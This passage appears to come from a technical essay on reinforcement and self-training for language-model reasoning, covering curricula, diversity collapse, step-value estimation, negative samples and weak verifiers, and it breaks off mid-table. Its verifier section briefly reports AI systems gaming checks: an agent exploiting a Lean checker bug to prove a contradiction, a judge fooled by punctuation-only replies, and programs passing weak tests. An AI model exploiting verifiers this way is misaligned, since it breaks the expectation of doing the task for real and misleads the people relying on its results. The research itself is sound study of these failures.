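The third premise, that training helps only with solutions in the data, is the weakest part of the argument, because what a model learns on one problem can carry over to others. In the ten-step example, suppose the training set also contains shorter problems made of the same kind of step. The success rates then depend on the probability of getting a single step right:

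| Probability of a correct step | Two-step problems | Four-step problems | Ten-step problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 billion |
| 0.3 | 1 in 11 | 1 in 123 | 1 in 169,000 |
| 0.6 | 1 in 3 | 1 in 8 | 1 in 165 |

At the start, only the two-step problems produce a useful number of correct answers. If training on these raises the probability of getting each step right to 0.3, the four-step problems also become useful, and training on them may raise it to 0.6. A program that draws 96 samples per problem then has a 44 per cent chance of solving a given ten-step problem, although its training data has contained no ten-step solutions.

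Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, tested this idea with GRPO. They trained models only on single operations, such as combining two encrypted numbers, in made-up algebraic systems, and tested them on chains of two to five operations. Of the problems that the base models had failed 128 times out of 128, 22.6 per cent became solvable at least one time in eight. The base models could probably have solved some of these problems, but only rarely. If each step in a five-step chain succeeds with probability 0.3, the whole chain succeeds about once in 400 attempts, and 128 attempts would all fail 73 per cent of the time. Even so, training on single steps made correct chains much more likely, which the third premise rules out. The training also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some operations they had already mastered.

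The gaps in difficulty between training problems must not be too large. In *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model to multiply. When they trained it only on 5-digit numbers, its accuracy stayed at zero for all 1,000 training steps because it never produced a correct answer to learn from. When they trained it on a mixture of 3- to 9-digit problems, it began to solve each length shortly after the one before it. When the mixture contained only 3-, 6- and 9-digit problems, progress stalled for long periods and accuracy on the 9-digit problems stayed at zero.

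These two experiments used policy gradients, but imitation can also progress from easier problems to harder ones. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) first trained a very small model, with 14 million parameters, on correct sums of numbers with up to 16 digits, written backwards so that the units come first. In each later round, the model answered 50,000 problems that were one digit longer and then trained on its own answers. It eventually added 100-digit numbers almost perfectly, without an answer key or even a filter for the new problems, because each round's model was accurate enough on slightly longer sums to provide training data for the next. In multiplication and maze solving, errors built up from round to round, and the method worked only with simple filters based on answer length and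 majority votes.

It is easy to tell which arithmetic problem is one step harder than another, but a mixed collection of mathematics or programming problems may not contain such a gradual progression. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) studied programming problems that strong pretrained models never solved in their allotted samples. Adding loosely related easier problems did not reliably help. With other aids, such as an early training stage that gives partial credit, some problems became solvable after a long plateau. The plateau could last hundreds or even thousands of training steps, so a short run may miss real gains.

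### New solutions and lost ones

Coverage may have fallen in Yue and colleagues' experiments because a model loses some solutions during training while gaining others, as *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues. Chen, Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with policy gradients on MATH, drawing 8 samples per problem, and followed individual test problems. Some problems with no correct answer in 256 attempts became solvable early in training. A larger number stopped being solvable as training continued, so the total number of solvable problems fell.

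Their explanation starts from how quickly pass@256 saturates. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its pass@256 is 1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶, which is practically 1. More training on that problem cannot raise its pass@256, but it makes the model's answers more alike, and the model may lose rare solutions to other problems as a result. Between the 5th and 20th passes over the training data, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6.

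Chen and colleagues then updated the model only on problems for which all 8 samples were wrong. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on both difficult benchmarks they tested. With no correct answers to reinforce, the updates could only make the sampled wrong answers less likely, which left more probability for other answers. Sample-and-filter cannot learn from these problems because it trains only on accepted answers.

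Other results from 2026 also show the losses but differ on the gains. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the loss to problems that the base model rarely solves. In a small sample, training may reinforce a different kind of answer before a rare correct one appears. The paper's remedy protects those rare solutions but does not add any that the base model lacks.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) presents a hybrid that combines a base model with its trained version during generation. In one test, the hybrid's pass@1 was 27.2 per cent, close to the trained model's 28.3, and its pass@256 was 72.5 per cent, above the trained model's 66.8 and the base model's 68.3. High accuracy therefore does not require giving up coverage. The paper cautions that this does not prove the hybrid found new reasoning paths, since 256 samples do not exhaust what a base model can write.

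*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found 13 internal features whose association with reasoning was near zero early in training and clearly positive by the end. This suggests that training creates some new mechanisms, though a feature can also be a more reliable version of something the base model does occasionally.

Much of the disagreement is over what counts as "new". Since almost no text has probability zero, an experiment can only show that a solution was too rare to appear in a given number of samples. For practical purposes, a rise from one in 10 billion to one in 165 is a new ability, even if the solution was possible before. The evidence supports the ceiling for isolated problems, where nothing else in the training set teaches the missing steps, but not as a general law.

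### Loss of variety over rounds

Each round of sampling and filtering starts from the variety of solutions that earlier rounds have left. Conditioning exactly on success would preserve the relative proportions of correct solutions, but a real dataset is a small sample. Suppose 5 per cent of a model's correct answers to a problem use an unusual method, and the program keeps ten correct answers at random. About 60 per cent of the time, none of the ten will use that method. In that case, an apprentice that imitates the ten perfectly will stop using the method on this problem, and later rounds cannot recover it unless the model learns it elsewhere.

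Policy gradient training can reduce the variety of answers even when the gradients are exact. In the simplest kind of policy, which stores a separate score for every answer, each update changes an answer's score in proportion to π(y)(R(y) − J), where π(y) is the answer's probability, R(y) is its reward, and J is the average reward. Suppose correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, and the only two correct answers have probabilities 0.2 and 0.1. Then J is 0.3, and their scores rise in proportion to 0.14 and 0.07. The likelier answer's score rises more, so the ratio between their probabilities grows beyond 2 to 1.

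This can be harmful when the less likely answer is better. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) constructs a case in which the expected reward rises at every step while coverage of the best answer becomes exponentially worse. Training eventually has to reverse this loss of coverage, which can take a very large number of steps. The example is artificial, but it proves that a rising reward curve does not guarantee that useful alternatives remain likely enough to be sampled.

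Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *B-STaR*, measured the decline in sample-and-filter over nine rounds on MATH with Mistral-7B. In each round, they drew 32 samples per problem and continued training from the previous model. The share of distinct equations among the correct solutions fell sharply. Coverage rose at first, then dropped almost to the level of a model trained only on the original solutions, while accuracy gains steadily shrank.

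Havrilla and colleagues saw a milder version of this in their runs, which restarted from the pretrained model and plateaued after two rounds. Solutions became more varied during those rounds, then their variety levelled off or fell slightly. The larger model kept producing differently worded solutions, but the underlying calculations did not become more varied. Counting distinct texts can therefore overstate how many approaches a model still has.

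### Keeping rare solutions

A higher temperature gives more varied samples but also more errors. Yue and colleagues found that their base models did worse above temperature 1, as the text became less coherent. Zeng and colleagues adjust both the temperature and the strictness of the filter in every round. They try several combinations on a small subset of problems and use the one that gives enough correct solutions without letting in too many bad ones. With this adjustment, coverage kept improving throughout training. Adding a learned judge that scores individual steps also slowed the loss of variety, perhaps because the judge does not favour the most common route to the right answer.

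The choice of training data can protect rare solutions. Removing duplicates gives an unusual solution as much weight as a common one. Havrilla and colleagues kept the accepted answers from earlier rounds, so a solution stayed in the data even if a later round failed to sample it. Training several models on different parts of the data can also help. In *Multiagent Finetuning* (2025), a single model's answers narrowed after several rounds of training on its own output, while the answers from a group of models stayed varied over five rounds.

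Policy-gradient training can include an equivalent of the exploration bonus used in game search. *ExTra* (2026) rewards answers that differ from other answers to the same problem. For one 1.5-billion-parameter model, this raised average pass@16 from 77.2 per cent with plain GRPO to 79.8 per cent, with larger gains on harder problems. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) varies only the first token of each answer, which reduced the number of training problems for which every sample was wrong.

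It also helps to spend less training on problems the model has already learned. Chen and colleagues compared a full run of 20 passes over the data with a run that stopped after 5, and with a method that gives most of the weight to problems the model has rarely or never solved. Each cell shows pass@1 and then pass@256, in per cent:

| Model | OlympiadBench | MinervaMath | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
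| Base model | 28.5 / 78.5 | 24.4 / 80.9 | 7.4 / 53.3 |
| 20 passes | 38.5 / 73.7 | 38.9 / 77.9 | 9.7 / 53.3 |
| 5 passes | 36.3 / 77.4 | 36.0 / 79.4 | 9.1 / 53.3 |
| Weight on unsolved problems | 37.1 / 78.5 | 37.1 / 81.1 | 9.9 / 63.3 |

The weighted method kept the base model's coverage and most of the gain in accuracy. Its advantage on AIME is only three problems out of 30.

Putting the hardest problems first has limits, however, because the model samples few correct answers to them. When *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty* compared training sets with equal sampling budgets, problems of medium difficulty gave the best average results. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) reformulates hard problems to make them easier, which made up to 18.9 per cent of previously unsolved training problems solvable, compared with 1 to 4 per cent for earlier methods.

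Once a model's outputs have lost variety, drawing more samples may help very little. *Inference-Time Diversity in RL-Trained Lean Theorem Provers* (2026) doubled the number of attempts per theorem from 32 to 64 and found no additional proofs. When the prompts suggested different proof outlines, the same model kept solving more theorems as the number of attempts grew.

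## What filtering does not record

Sampling and filtering can lose rare solutions altogether. The training data do not record which steps mattered in the solutions that pass the filter, and they contain none of the rejected answers.

### One game and one answer

For every move of a self-play game, AlphaGo Zero stores a probability for each of the 361 points and for passing, based on 1,600 simulations. A 200-move game yields 200 of these distributions and a record of who won. The loser's positions are as useful as the winner's because AlphaGo Zero ran a search on each one.

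A 200-token answer that passes the filter also provides 200 training targets, but each target is only the token the model sampled. The imitation loss sums −log π over these tokens with equal weight, and rejected answers contribute nothing to it.

The result of a Go game and a right-or-wrong verdict on a language model's answer each provide at most one bit of outside information. If the model succeeds 1 per cent of the time, the verdict provides only 0.08 bits on average, because it is nearly always the same. The Go data are richer because the search computes a comparison of moves at every position, and the visit counts preserve it.

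### What one solution teaches

Suppose a model answers the earlier question about eggs (5 eggs from 3 boxes of 12 break) in five lines. The first is a detour, the second is an error and the third corrects it. As before, the model's chance of success is 0.30 at the start, 1/30 after the wrong product and 0.70 after the right one. Assume also that the detour changes nothing and that the chance is 0.98 after the subtraction. The last three columns give the weight of each line in training:

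| Line | Chance of success afterwards | Imitation | Policy gradient | Per-step values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A box has two rows of 6. | 0.30 | 1 | +0.70 | 0 |
| 3 × 12 = 32. | 0.03 | 1 | +0.70 | −0.27 |
| Check: 12 + 12 + 12 = 36. | 0.70 | 1 | +0.70 | +0.67 |
| 36 − 5 = 31. | 0.98 | 1 | +0.70 | +0.28 |
| Answer: 31. | 1.00 | 1 | +0.70 | +0.02 |

Imitation makes all five lines more likely, including the error. A policy gradient with a baseline of 0.30 does the same, because it gives every line the weight R − b = 0.70. A method with per-step values instead weights each line by its advantage, the amount by which it changed the chance of success. The advantages add up to 0.70, so this method divides the credit among the lines instead of giving each line all of it.

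Over many answers, the two simpler methods also discourage the error. Of 30 answers that contain the wrong product, one is correct on average. The policy gradient gives that answer a weight of +0.70 and the other 29 a weight of −0.30. The average weight is −0.27, which equals the advantage. Imitation trains only on the correct answer, but the wrong product still becomes rarer because few of the accepted answers contain it. When each problem has only a few accepted answers, the errors that stay in the data depend on chance.

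The correction is worth learning, and per-step values give it the largest weight. Imitation trains the model to produce both the correction and the mistake that made it necessary. None of the three methods discourages the detour of making a mistake and then correcting it. Discouraging it would require something like a penalty on length.

*RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* (Setlur, Garg and colleagues, 2024) gives a real example. Betty has half the money for a $100 wallet, and relatives give her $15 and $30. A model correctly answers that she needs $5 more, but it first calculates the total she needs as 100 × 2 = 200 and then ignores the result. That line has a low estimated advantage.

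Researchers tested how steps that usually lead to wrong answers affect training by inserting them into solutions that still ended correctly. A filter on final answers would have accepted all these solutions. A model trained on them performed worse than the model that had generated the original solutions, and often wrote more of the bad steps.

### Counting successes from each prefix

Estimating the value of a step does not require a tree. A program can return to any prefix of an answer, meaning the question and the first few lines, and let the model continue from there several times. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, use this to replace the value network in PPO. From each prefix s they sample K continuations and calculate

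V̂(s) = (number of correct continuations) / K

The advantage of a line is V̂ after the line minus V̂ before it, and every token in the line gets that weight. The continuations are used only to estimate the prefixes' values, and the model trains on the original answer. The estimate is correct on average for any K, even 1, whereas a value network can be consistently wrong about some kinds of prefix.

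Kazemnejad and colleagues found that PPO's value network was barely better than chance at ranking alternative next steps. This may explain why GRPO does well without a value network. They also found that most steps hardly change the chance of success, so a few steps deserve most of the credit. On MATH and GSM8K, their method was more accurate than PPO, GRPO and ReST-EM, and it matched the other methods' best results in as little as a third of the time. Every method trained on 64 answers per question, not counting the extra continuations their method generated.

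Generating those continuations takes a lot of compute. A ten-step solution has ten prefixes to measure, including the bare question, so K = 8 takes 80 continuations. Continuations from later prefixes are shorter. If all steps are equally long, scoring one solution generates as much text as drawing 44 new ones with sample-and-filter.

Each step takes roughly as many network evaluations as a Go search. At 50 tokens per step, 44 answers take 22,000 evaluations, or 2,200 per step, compared with about 1,600 per move in AlphaGo Zero. But the language model's network is far larger, and the result is much cruder because it is only a count out of eight for the one step the model took, with no information about the alternatives. A continuation must also run to the end of the answer, whereas a Go simulation stops at the first new position.

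The standard error of V̂ is √(V(1 − V)/K). An advantage is the difference between two such estimates, so their variances add. For the first four lines about eggs, this gives:

| Line | True advantage | Error, K = 8 | Error, K = 32 | Error, K = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | 0 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Wrong product | −0.27 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Correction | +0.67 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Subtraction | +0.28 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

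With eight continuations, the correction is easy to detect, but the wrong product is only about one and a half standard errors below zero, and the detour can easily get as much credit as the subtraction. Small effects take far more continuations to measure. If the chance of success is about 0.5, it takes 800 continuations per prefix for a change of 0.05 to be twice its standard error.

### Step scorers and cheaper estimates

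Noise does limited harm if it averages out over many updates, but it matters more when a program turns the counts into fixed labels. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) labels a step as good if at least one continuation from it reaches the right answer. With four continuations per step from a 70-billion-parameter model, 86 per cent of the labels on GSM8K were correct. In the egg example, this rule would label the harmless detour as bad 24 per cent of the time and the wrong product as good 13 per cent of the time.

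Researchers can use the labels to train a step scorer, a model that reads a prefix and judges its latest step. Scoring a new step then takes one evaluation instead of several full continuations, but the scorer can make systematic errors. Step labels also do not guarantee better training. Havrilla and colleagues trained a model to write lines labeled as good based on such counts, and it performed worse than their model trained with expert iteration.

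Recent work tries to reduce the computation needed for the estimates. Xiong, Payani and Fekri (2026), in *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling*, examined 100 wrong answers by hand and found that the position of the first error varied widely, so judging only the final answer gives little indication of where the reasoning went wrong. They compare two possible next steps after the same prefix, using eight continuations of each. One round covers about 3,000 problems with four prefixes each, for a total of about 192,000 continuations. For the easier benchmarks, a small model writes the continuations, since the comparison only has to rank the two steps.

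The method trains on a pair of steps only if one step's estimated chance of success is about 1.5 times the other's. If these estimates came only from counting successes in eight attempts, two equally good steps that each succeed half the time would pass this test 49 per cent of the time. The method also uses a learned estimate of success at each step, which should reduce the noise.

*TPPO* (2026) instead improves the value network by building up the predicted chance of success as a running sum of log-odds, which requires no extra continuations. In the egg example, the wrong product lowers the log-odds by 2.5 and the correction raises them by 4.2.

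### What wrong answers add

In their main experiment, Setlur and colleagues had GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro write new mathematics problems with solutions, and trained two 7-billion-parameter models on them. They then applied one round of sample-and-filter, drawing 100 samples per problem and keeping at most four correct solutions. This improved the results about as much as doubling the number of problems.

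One method also trains on wrong answers. It estimates the chance of success after every step and finds the first step where that chance is lowest. It then trains the model to prefer a correct solution over the wrong answer cut off at that step, using direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of one text relative to another. The gain was equivalent to having eight times as many problems. Pairing complete correct answers with complete wrong ones did not improve the starting model. Such pairs also discourage the valid steps in a wrong answer.

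The eightfold figure corresponds to a modest reduction in errors. The measured error rate fell with the number of problems D as D^−0.15 on GSM8K and D^−0.05 on MATH, so eight times as many problems would remove about 27 per cent of the errors on GSM8K and 10 per cent on MATH. The figure also leaves out the compute used to generate the continuations.

Taking more samples does not correct every error in the estimates. If a model has learned to recover from a bad step on its training problems, most continuations from that step succeed, so the step looks good and training reinforces it. In a test on a small path-finding task, a model that had already memorised its training data gained nothing from its wrong answers.

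Wrong answers can be useful even without step values. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, split a policy gradient method into two parts. One part only makes correct answers more likely, and the other only makes wrong answers less likely. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 7,500 MATH problems, with eight new answers to each problem in every batch. Each cell shows pass@1 and then pass@256, in per cent:

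| Training | MATH | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 63.2 / 96.9 | 6.1 / 46.7 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 / 91.2 | 11.6 / 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 / 96.9 | 10.0 / 53.3 |
| PPO | 76.6 / 96.3 | 8.5 / 43.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 / 95.5 | 10.3 / 50.0 |
| Both, correct answers at one-tenth weight | 76.6 / 96.7 | 10.6 / 56.7 |

Training on wrong answers alone gave almost all of the gain in single-sample accuracy on MATH and kept the base model's coverage. Training on correct answers alone reduced coverage there by 5.7 points. The AIME figures are less certain because a single problem changes pass@256 by 3.3 points.

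Gradients from wrong and correct answers affect other valid answers differently. Suppose a model can continue in three ways with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, where the first is wrong and the other two are valid. If it samples the first and fails, the scores of the three change in proportion to −0.25, +0.20 and +0.05. Both valid continuations' scores rise in proportion to how likely they already were. If the model samples the second and succeeds, the changes are −0.20, +0.24 and −0.04, so the third continuation's score falls even though it is also valid. Updates from wrong answers also stop once the model no longer makes the mistake, while updates from correct answers continue.

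Under this mechanism, the model's existing preferences determine what replaces a wrong answer. Zhu and colleagues recommend the weighted version for models that are already strong. Their second model, Qwen3-4B, is an extreme case because it could already solve most MATH problems, scoring 94.5 per cent in its separate thinking mode. Training its ordinary mode on wrong answers alone brought that mode to 94.0 per cent, while training on correct answers alone did not improve it.

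Models learn more from some wrong answers than from others. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) trains a separate model to write wrong answers with plausible reasoning, and cites earlier evidence that near misses are much more useful for training than random errors.

### When every answer is wrong

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, found that wrong answers can also do harm. They compared sample-and-filter with several policy gradient methods on a pool of about 860,000 mathematics problems, using 1,024 problems per iteration and four answers to each. The filtered version continued from the current model and drew new answers in every iteration. The scores are averages over three benchmarks, in per cent:

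| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| Sample-and-filter | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| Sample-and-filter with limited updates | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Plain policy gradient | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| Plain policy gradient, mixed results only | 56.4 | 28.5 |

The version with limited updates uses two techniques from PPO. It corrects for the growing difference between the current model and the one that generated the answers, and it caps that correction. With these techniques, a method that never trains on a wrong answer came within 1 percentage point of GRPO on both models.

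The plain policy gradient method rewards a correct answer with +1 and a wrong one with −1. When all four answers to a problem are wrong, the update makes them all less likely without indicating a better one. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so a problem with four equal results has no effect. When Xiong and colleagues removed such problems from the plain method, most of the improvement came from dropping those with only wrong answers. Dropping those with only correct answers, or rescaling the rewards as GRPO does, added little.

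This accounts for much of GRPO's lead over a plain policy gradient, but it cannot explain GRPO's lead over sample-and-filter, which drops the same problems automatically. That lead seems to come from the greater variety of GRPO's answers. Sample-and-filter learned faster for about 100 iterations, then slowed as its answers became more alike, and GRPO overtook it.

The harm from all-wrong problems appears to conflict with Chen and colleagues' result, where training only on such problems raised pass@256. But the two experiments measured different things, and pushing a model away from its usual answers can lower its average accuracy while increasing the number of problems it solves at least once. The choice of model may matter too, because the removed probability goes to outputs that were already likely under the model. In the comparison above, the plain policy gradient trailed simple filtering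 on Llama by a large margin relative to the scores, but beat it on Qwen.

### Whether expert iteration keeps up with policy gradients

In Havrilla and colleagues' experiments, expert iteration did slightly better than PPO. Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, found that PPO did better. They trained language models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters from scratch on mathematical text, so that they would know exactly what was in the training data. They then trained the models further on GSM8K with either PPO or expert iteration. For expert iteration, they used the usual loop with restarts and 64 answers per problem.

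Expert iteration consistently performed worse than PPO. In one case, a 150-million-parameter model reached 60 per cent on GSM8K with PPO but was still below 45 per cent after three rounds of expert iteration. The two methods used roughly comparable numbers of training examples, and changing the learning rate shifted the first round's result by only 1 or 2 points.

Part of the difference concerns the format of the answers. Most of the models had read solutions in several formats, including program code and words. PPO settled on a single format within the first pass over the problems, which coincided with its largest gain in accuracy. Expert iteration changed the mix of formats only slightly, and a few rounds may not be enough to settle on one. If two formats are equally common and one succeeds twice as often, filtering doubles the odds of the more successful format in each round, so its share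 rises from 50 to 67, 80 and 89 per cent, assuming that the success rates stay the same and the model reproduces the shares exactly. But the choice of format cannot be the whole explanation, because the model in the 60 per cent example had read only one of these solution datasets.

Zhao, Meterez and colleagues suspect the restarts are the cause, since each round has to change the same pretrained model again. But restarts alone cannot explain the disagreement, because Havrilla's team also restarted and found it essential. Their Llama-2 models were far larger, had broad pretraining and, in the main comparison, were trained on human solutions before the first samples were drawn. Such a model may need only a modest adjustment, which two rounds can supply, while a small model with several competing ways of answering needs a larger one.

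A third difference is how often each method draws new answers from the model as it changes. In *Echo Chamber*, PPO did this over a thousand times and expert iteration three times. *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) tested the difference more directly, using Qwen3-4B-Base and a synthetic task about filtering and transforming lists of whole numbers. On sets of 100 problems, GRPO drew 19,200 answers from the current model over 300 steps, while sample-and-filter drew the same number all at once from the base model. GRPO led by 8.4 points when the problems were easy and 9.2 points when they were mixed, even though only sample-and-filter had its settings tuned, over 27 runs.

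A third comparison used the 73 problems that the base model solved only sometimes. GRPO reached 77.8 per cent and sample-and-filter 66.9, no better than the base model's 67.3. When sample-and-filter drew its answers in three rounds, each time continuing from the latest model, it reached 70.1 per cent, closing about 30 per cent of the gap with GRPO. That gain of 3.2 points is not much larger than the variation of up to 2.3 points from running the same test on a different machine.

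The table brings these comparisons together. Accuracies are comparable only within a row.

| Comparison | New answers for filtering | Training starts from | Filtering | Policy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Havrilla and colleagues, 7B | 2 rounds | Pretrained model | 48% | 43–46% (PPO) |
| Xiong and colleagues, Qwen | Every iteration | Current model | 56.1% | 56.3% (GRPO) |
| Zhao, Meterez and colleagues, 150M | 3 rounds | Pretrained model | Below 45% | 60% (PPO) |
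| Chaudhry, one draw | Once | Pretrained model | 66.9% | 77.8% (GRPO) |
| Chaudhry, three draws | 3 rounds | Current model | 70.1% | 77.8% (GRPO) |

The most plausible reason filtering kept up in the second row and fell behind in the last three is how often new samples were drawn, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to settle it. In Chaudhry's experiments, GRPO also learned from wrong answers and used a higher learning rate than the filtered runs on the 73 problems. The filter also had no limit on accepted answers per problem, which left its data unbalanced. In the mixed set, only 595 of 7,961 accepted answers came from the hard third of the problems, where GRPO made most of its gains. Chaudhry did not test a filter with such a limit, or one that draws new answers at every step.

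## Exact results in games, imperfect checks in language

Most of the comparisons so far treated the verifier's judgments as correct. A weak verifier does more lasting harm than a weak sampler, which mainly wastes computation because the filter discards its bad answers. The wrong answers a weak verifier accepts become training data, so the model that generates the next round's samples has learned to produce them.

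### When one wrong answer in fifty passes

Suppose a model solves a problem 5 per cent of the time, and the verifier accepts every correct answer and 2 per cent of the wrong ones. Of 1,000 samples, 50 are correct and 950 are wrong. All 50 correct answers pass, and so do 19 wrong ones. That makes 19 of the 69 accepted answers wrong, or 28 per cent. On harder problems, the same verifier produces much worse data:

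| Success rate | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 300 | 14 | 4% |
| 5% | 50 | 19 | 28% |
| 0.5% | 5 | 20 | 80% |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 20 | 99.5% |

From the second row down, the number of wrong answers hardly changes, while the number of correct ones falls toward zero. Drawing more samples doesn't reduce the share of wrong answers, because both numbers grow in proportion. To keep that share at 10 per cent when the success rate is 0.5 per cent, the verifier could accept only about one in 1,800 wrong answers. This is awkward for methods that protect rare solutions by giving hard problems more samples or more weight, since the accepted answers to those problems are the least reliable.

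Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, derived the same formula and checked it on mathematics problems. They grouped problems by the number of attempts a model needed to produce both an accepted and a rejected answer, then asked human experts to re-examine the accepted ones. The experts judged 28 per cent of the accepted answers wrong for problems that needed two attempts, 35 per cent for those that needed three or four, and 49 per cent for those that needed five to eight. Two language models that re-examined the same answers found at most about half as many errors.

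Rao and colleagues trained models with DPO on pairs of accepted and rejected answers. Going from 2 to 16 samples per problem tripled the number of pairs for Llama-3.1-8B, but the average score on five benchmarks fell from 21.7 to 20.7. False acceptances may not be the whole cause, because a correct answer that took many attempts is also one the model was unlikely to produce, so learning it requires a larger change to the model.

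Over several rounds, the outcome depends on whether the verifier repeats its mistakes. If its errors are independent and the model imitates its training data exactly, each round multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 50 (1 divided by 0.02). A success rate of 5 per cent then rises to 72 per cent after one round and 99 per cent after two. A rate of 0.5 per cent rises to 20 and then 93 per cent, because the first round's training data, though 80 per cent wrong, are still more accurate than the model's original samples.

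However, a fixed set of tests accepts the same wrong program every time, so after one round of exact imitation the filter has nothing left to remove. Further rounds leave the success rate at 72 per cent in the first case and 20 per cent in the second.

### Verifiers from most to least reliable

1. *Game rules* determine the winner by definition, so the only possible gap is between the rules and the game people mean to play. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program that won 99.9 per cent of its games against the open-source Go program KataGo, playing without search, by luring it into passing too early. The game then ends, and the Tromp-Taylor rules deny KataGo the points for a territory that contains a few stray enemy stones. Human players would normally remove such stones as dead.
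2. *Proof checkers* accept a proof only if every step follows, unless the checker itself has a bug. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) describes several such bugs in the checker Lean that AI systems helped to find, since fixed. An OpenAI agent turned one of them into two different proofs of a contradiction, from which any statement follows. A valid proof can also be of the wrong statement. In *AI4SLT* (2026), a project to formalise statistical learning theory, three false target statements survived repeated review by AI, and a human found them by constructing counterexamples.
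3. *Unit tests* check a program only on selected inputs. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, give the example of a program that should return the positive numbers in a list. It wrongly converted decimals to whole numbers, and passed because the tests contained only whole numbers.
4. *Answer matching* compares the last line with a known answer and ignores the reasoning. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found correct answers with faulty reasoning at every sample size it tested. Simple matching rules also reject many correct answers, according to *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025). That wastes samples but puts no errors into the data.
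5. *Learned judges and reward models* can accept answers with no content. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), GPT-4o accepted replies consisting only of punctuation, such as a colon, up to 35 per cent of the time. Adding more judges can make this worse if they share blind spots, as *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* warns.
6. *A majority vote* among the model's own answers brings in no outside information. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a model trained this way ended up answering 0 to different science questions. In one case its reasoning had correctly arrived at 68.4 grams, but all its samples agreed on 0 and so earned full reward.

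The order of the middle entries depends on the purpose. If only the final number matters, matching it against a reliable answer key is nearly exact. A thorough set of tests can be a better check than a badly formalised theorem.

### Repeated sampling against weak tests

Stroebl and colleagues measured how much weak tests matter by running programs that had passed the original HumanEval tests on a much larger set of tests. With unlimited attempts, a model that can write a passing program will eventually do so. Its accuracy is then the share of its passing programs that are correct, which more sampling cannot raise. This share was lower for weaker models, and several of them could not match the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many attempts they had.

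Later attempts go mainly to harder tasks, because programs for the easy ones pass the check early. When a wrong program was assumed to do four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the best limit for each of four models was five attempts or fewer, even if computation was free.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* reports that stronger models' wrong outputs pass fixed checks more often. Errors can still make up a smaller share of a stronger model's accepted outputs, because it produces fewer wrong outputs to begin with. Suppose a weak model is right 5 per cent of the time and 2 per cent of its wrong programs pass, while a strong model is right 60 per cent of the time and 10 per cent of its wrong programs pass. The strong model's wrong programs are five times as likely to pass, but they make up only 6 per cent of its accepted programs, compared with 28 per cent for the weak model.

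Stroebl and colleagues expected the same problem in training data selected by such tests, and *HARDTESTGEN* (2025) reports supporting evidence from fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on sets of 5,000 sampled programs. Training on programs that had passed thorough tests raised pass@5 and pass@10 but slightly lowered pass@1, which measures single-sample accuracy. Training on programs that had failed those tests lowered the results more. Better tests therefore made the filter more useful.

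### Selecting by a learned score

A reward model scores each answer instead of marking it right or wrong, so a filter can keep the best-scoring of n samples. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used OpenAI's GPT-3 models to study what happens as n grows. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true scores. They then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict which of two answers the large model would score higher. When a smaller model selected the best of n answers, the true score first rose as n grew and then fell, a decline called over-optimisation.

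The gain in the true score followed the formula

gain = d(α − βd), with d = √KL and KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Here KL is the distance of the selected answers from the original model, and α and β depend on the reward model. The gain is largest at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at d = α/β. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula to values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

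Best-of-n selection is slow to over-optimise because the distance grows only with the logarithm of n. If the peak came at n = 100, the gain would not fall to zero until n was about 5 million. Repeated rounds get there much faster. If an apprentice learns to write answers exactly as good as the best of 100, the best of 100 of *its* samples is equivalent to the best of 10,000 from the original model. With the same reward model in every round, the formula gives:

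| Round | Equivalent n | True gain, relative to the peak |
|---|---|---|
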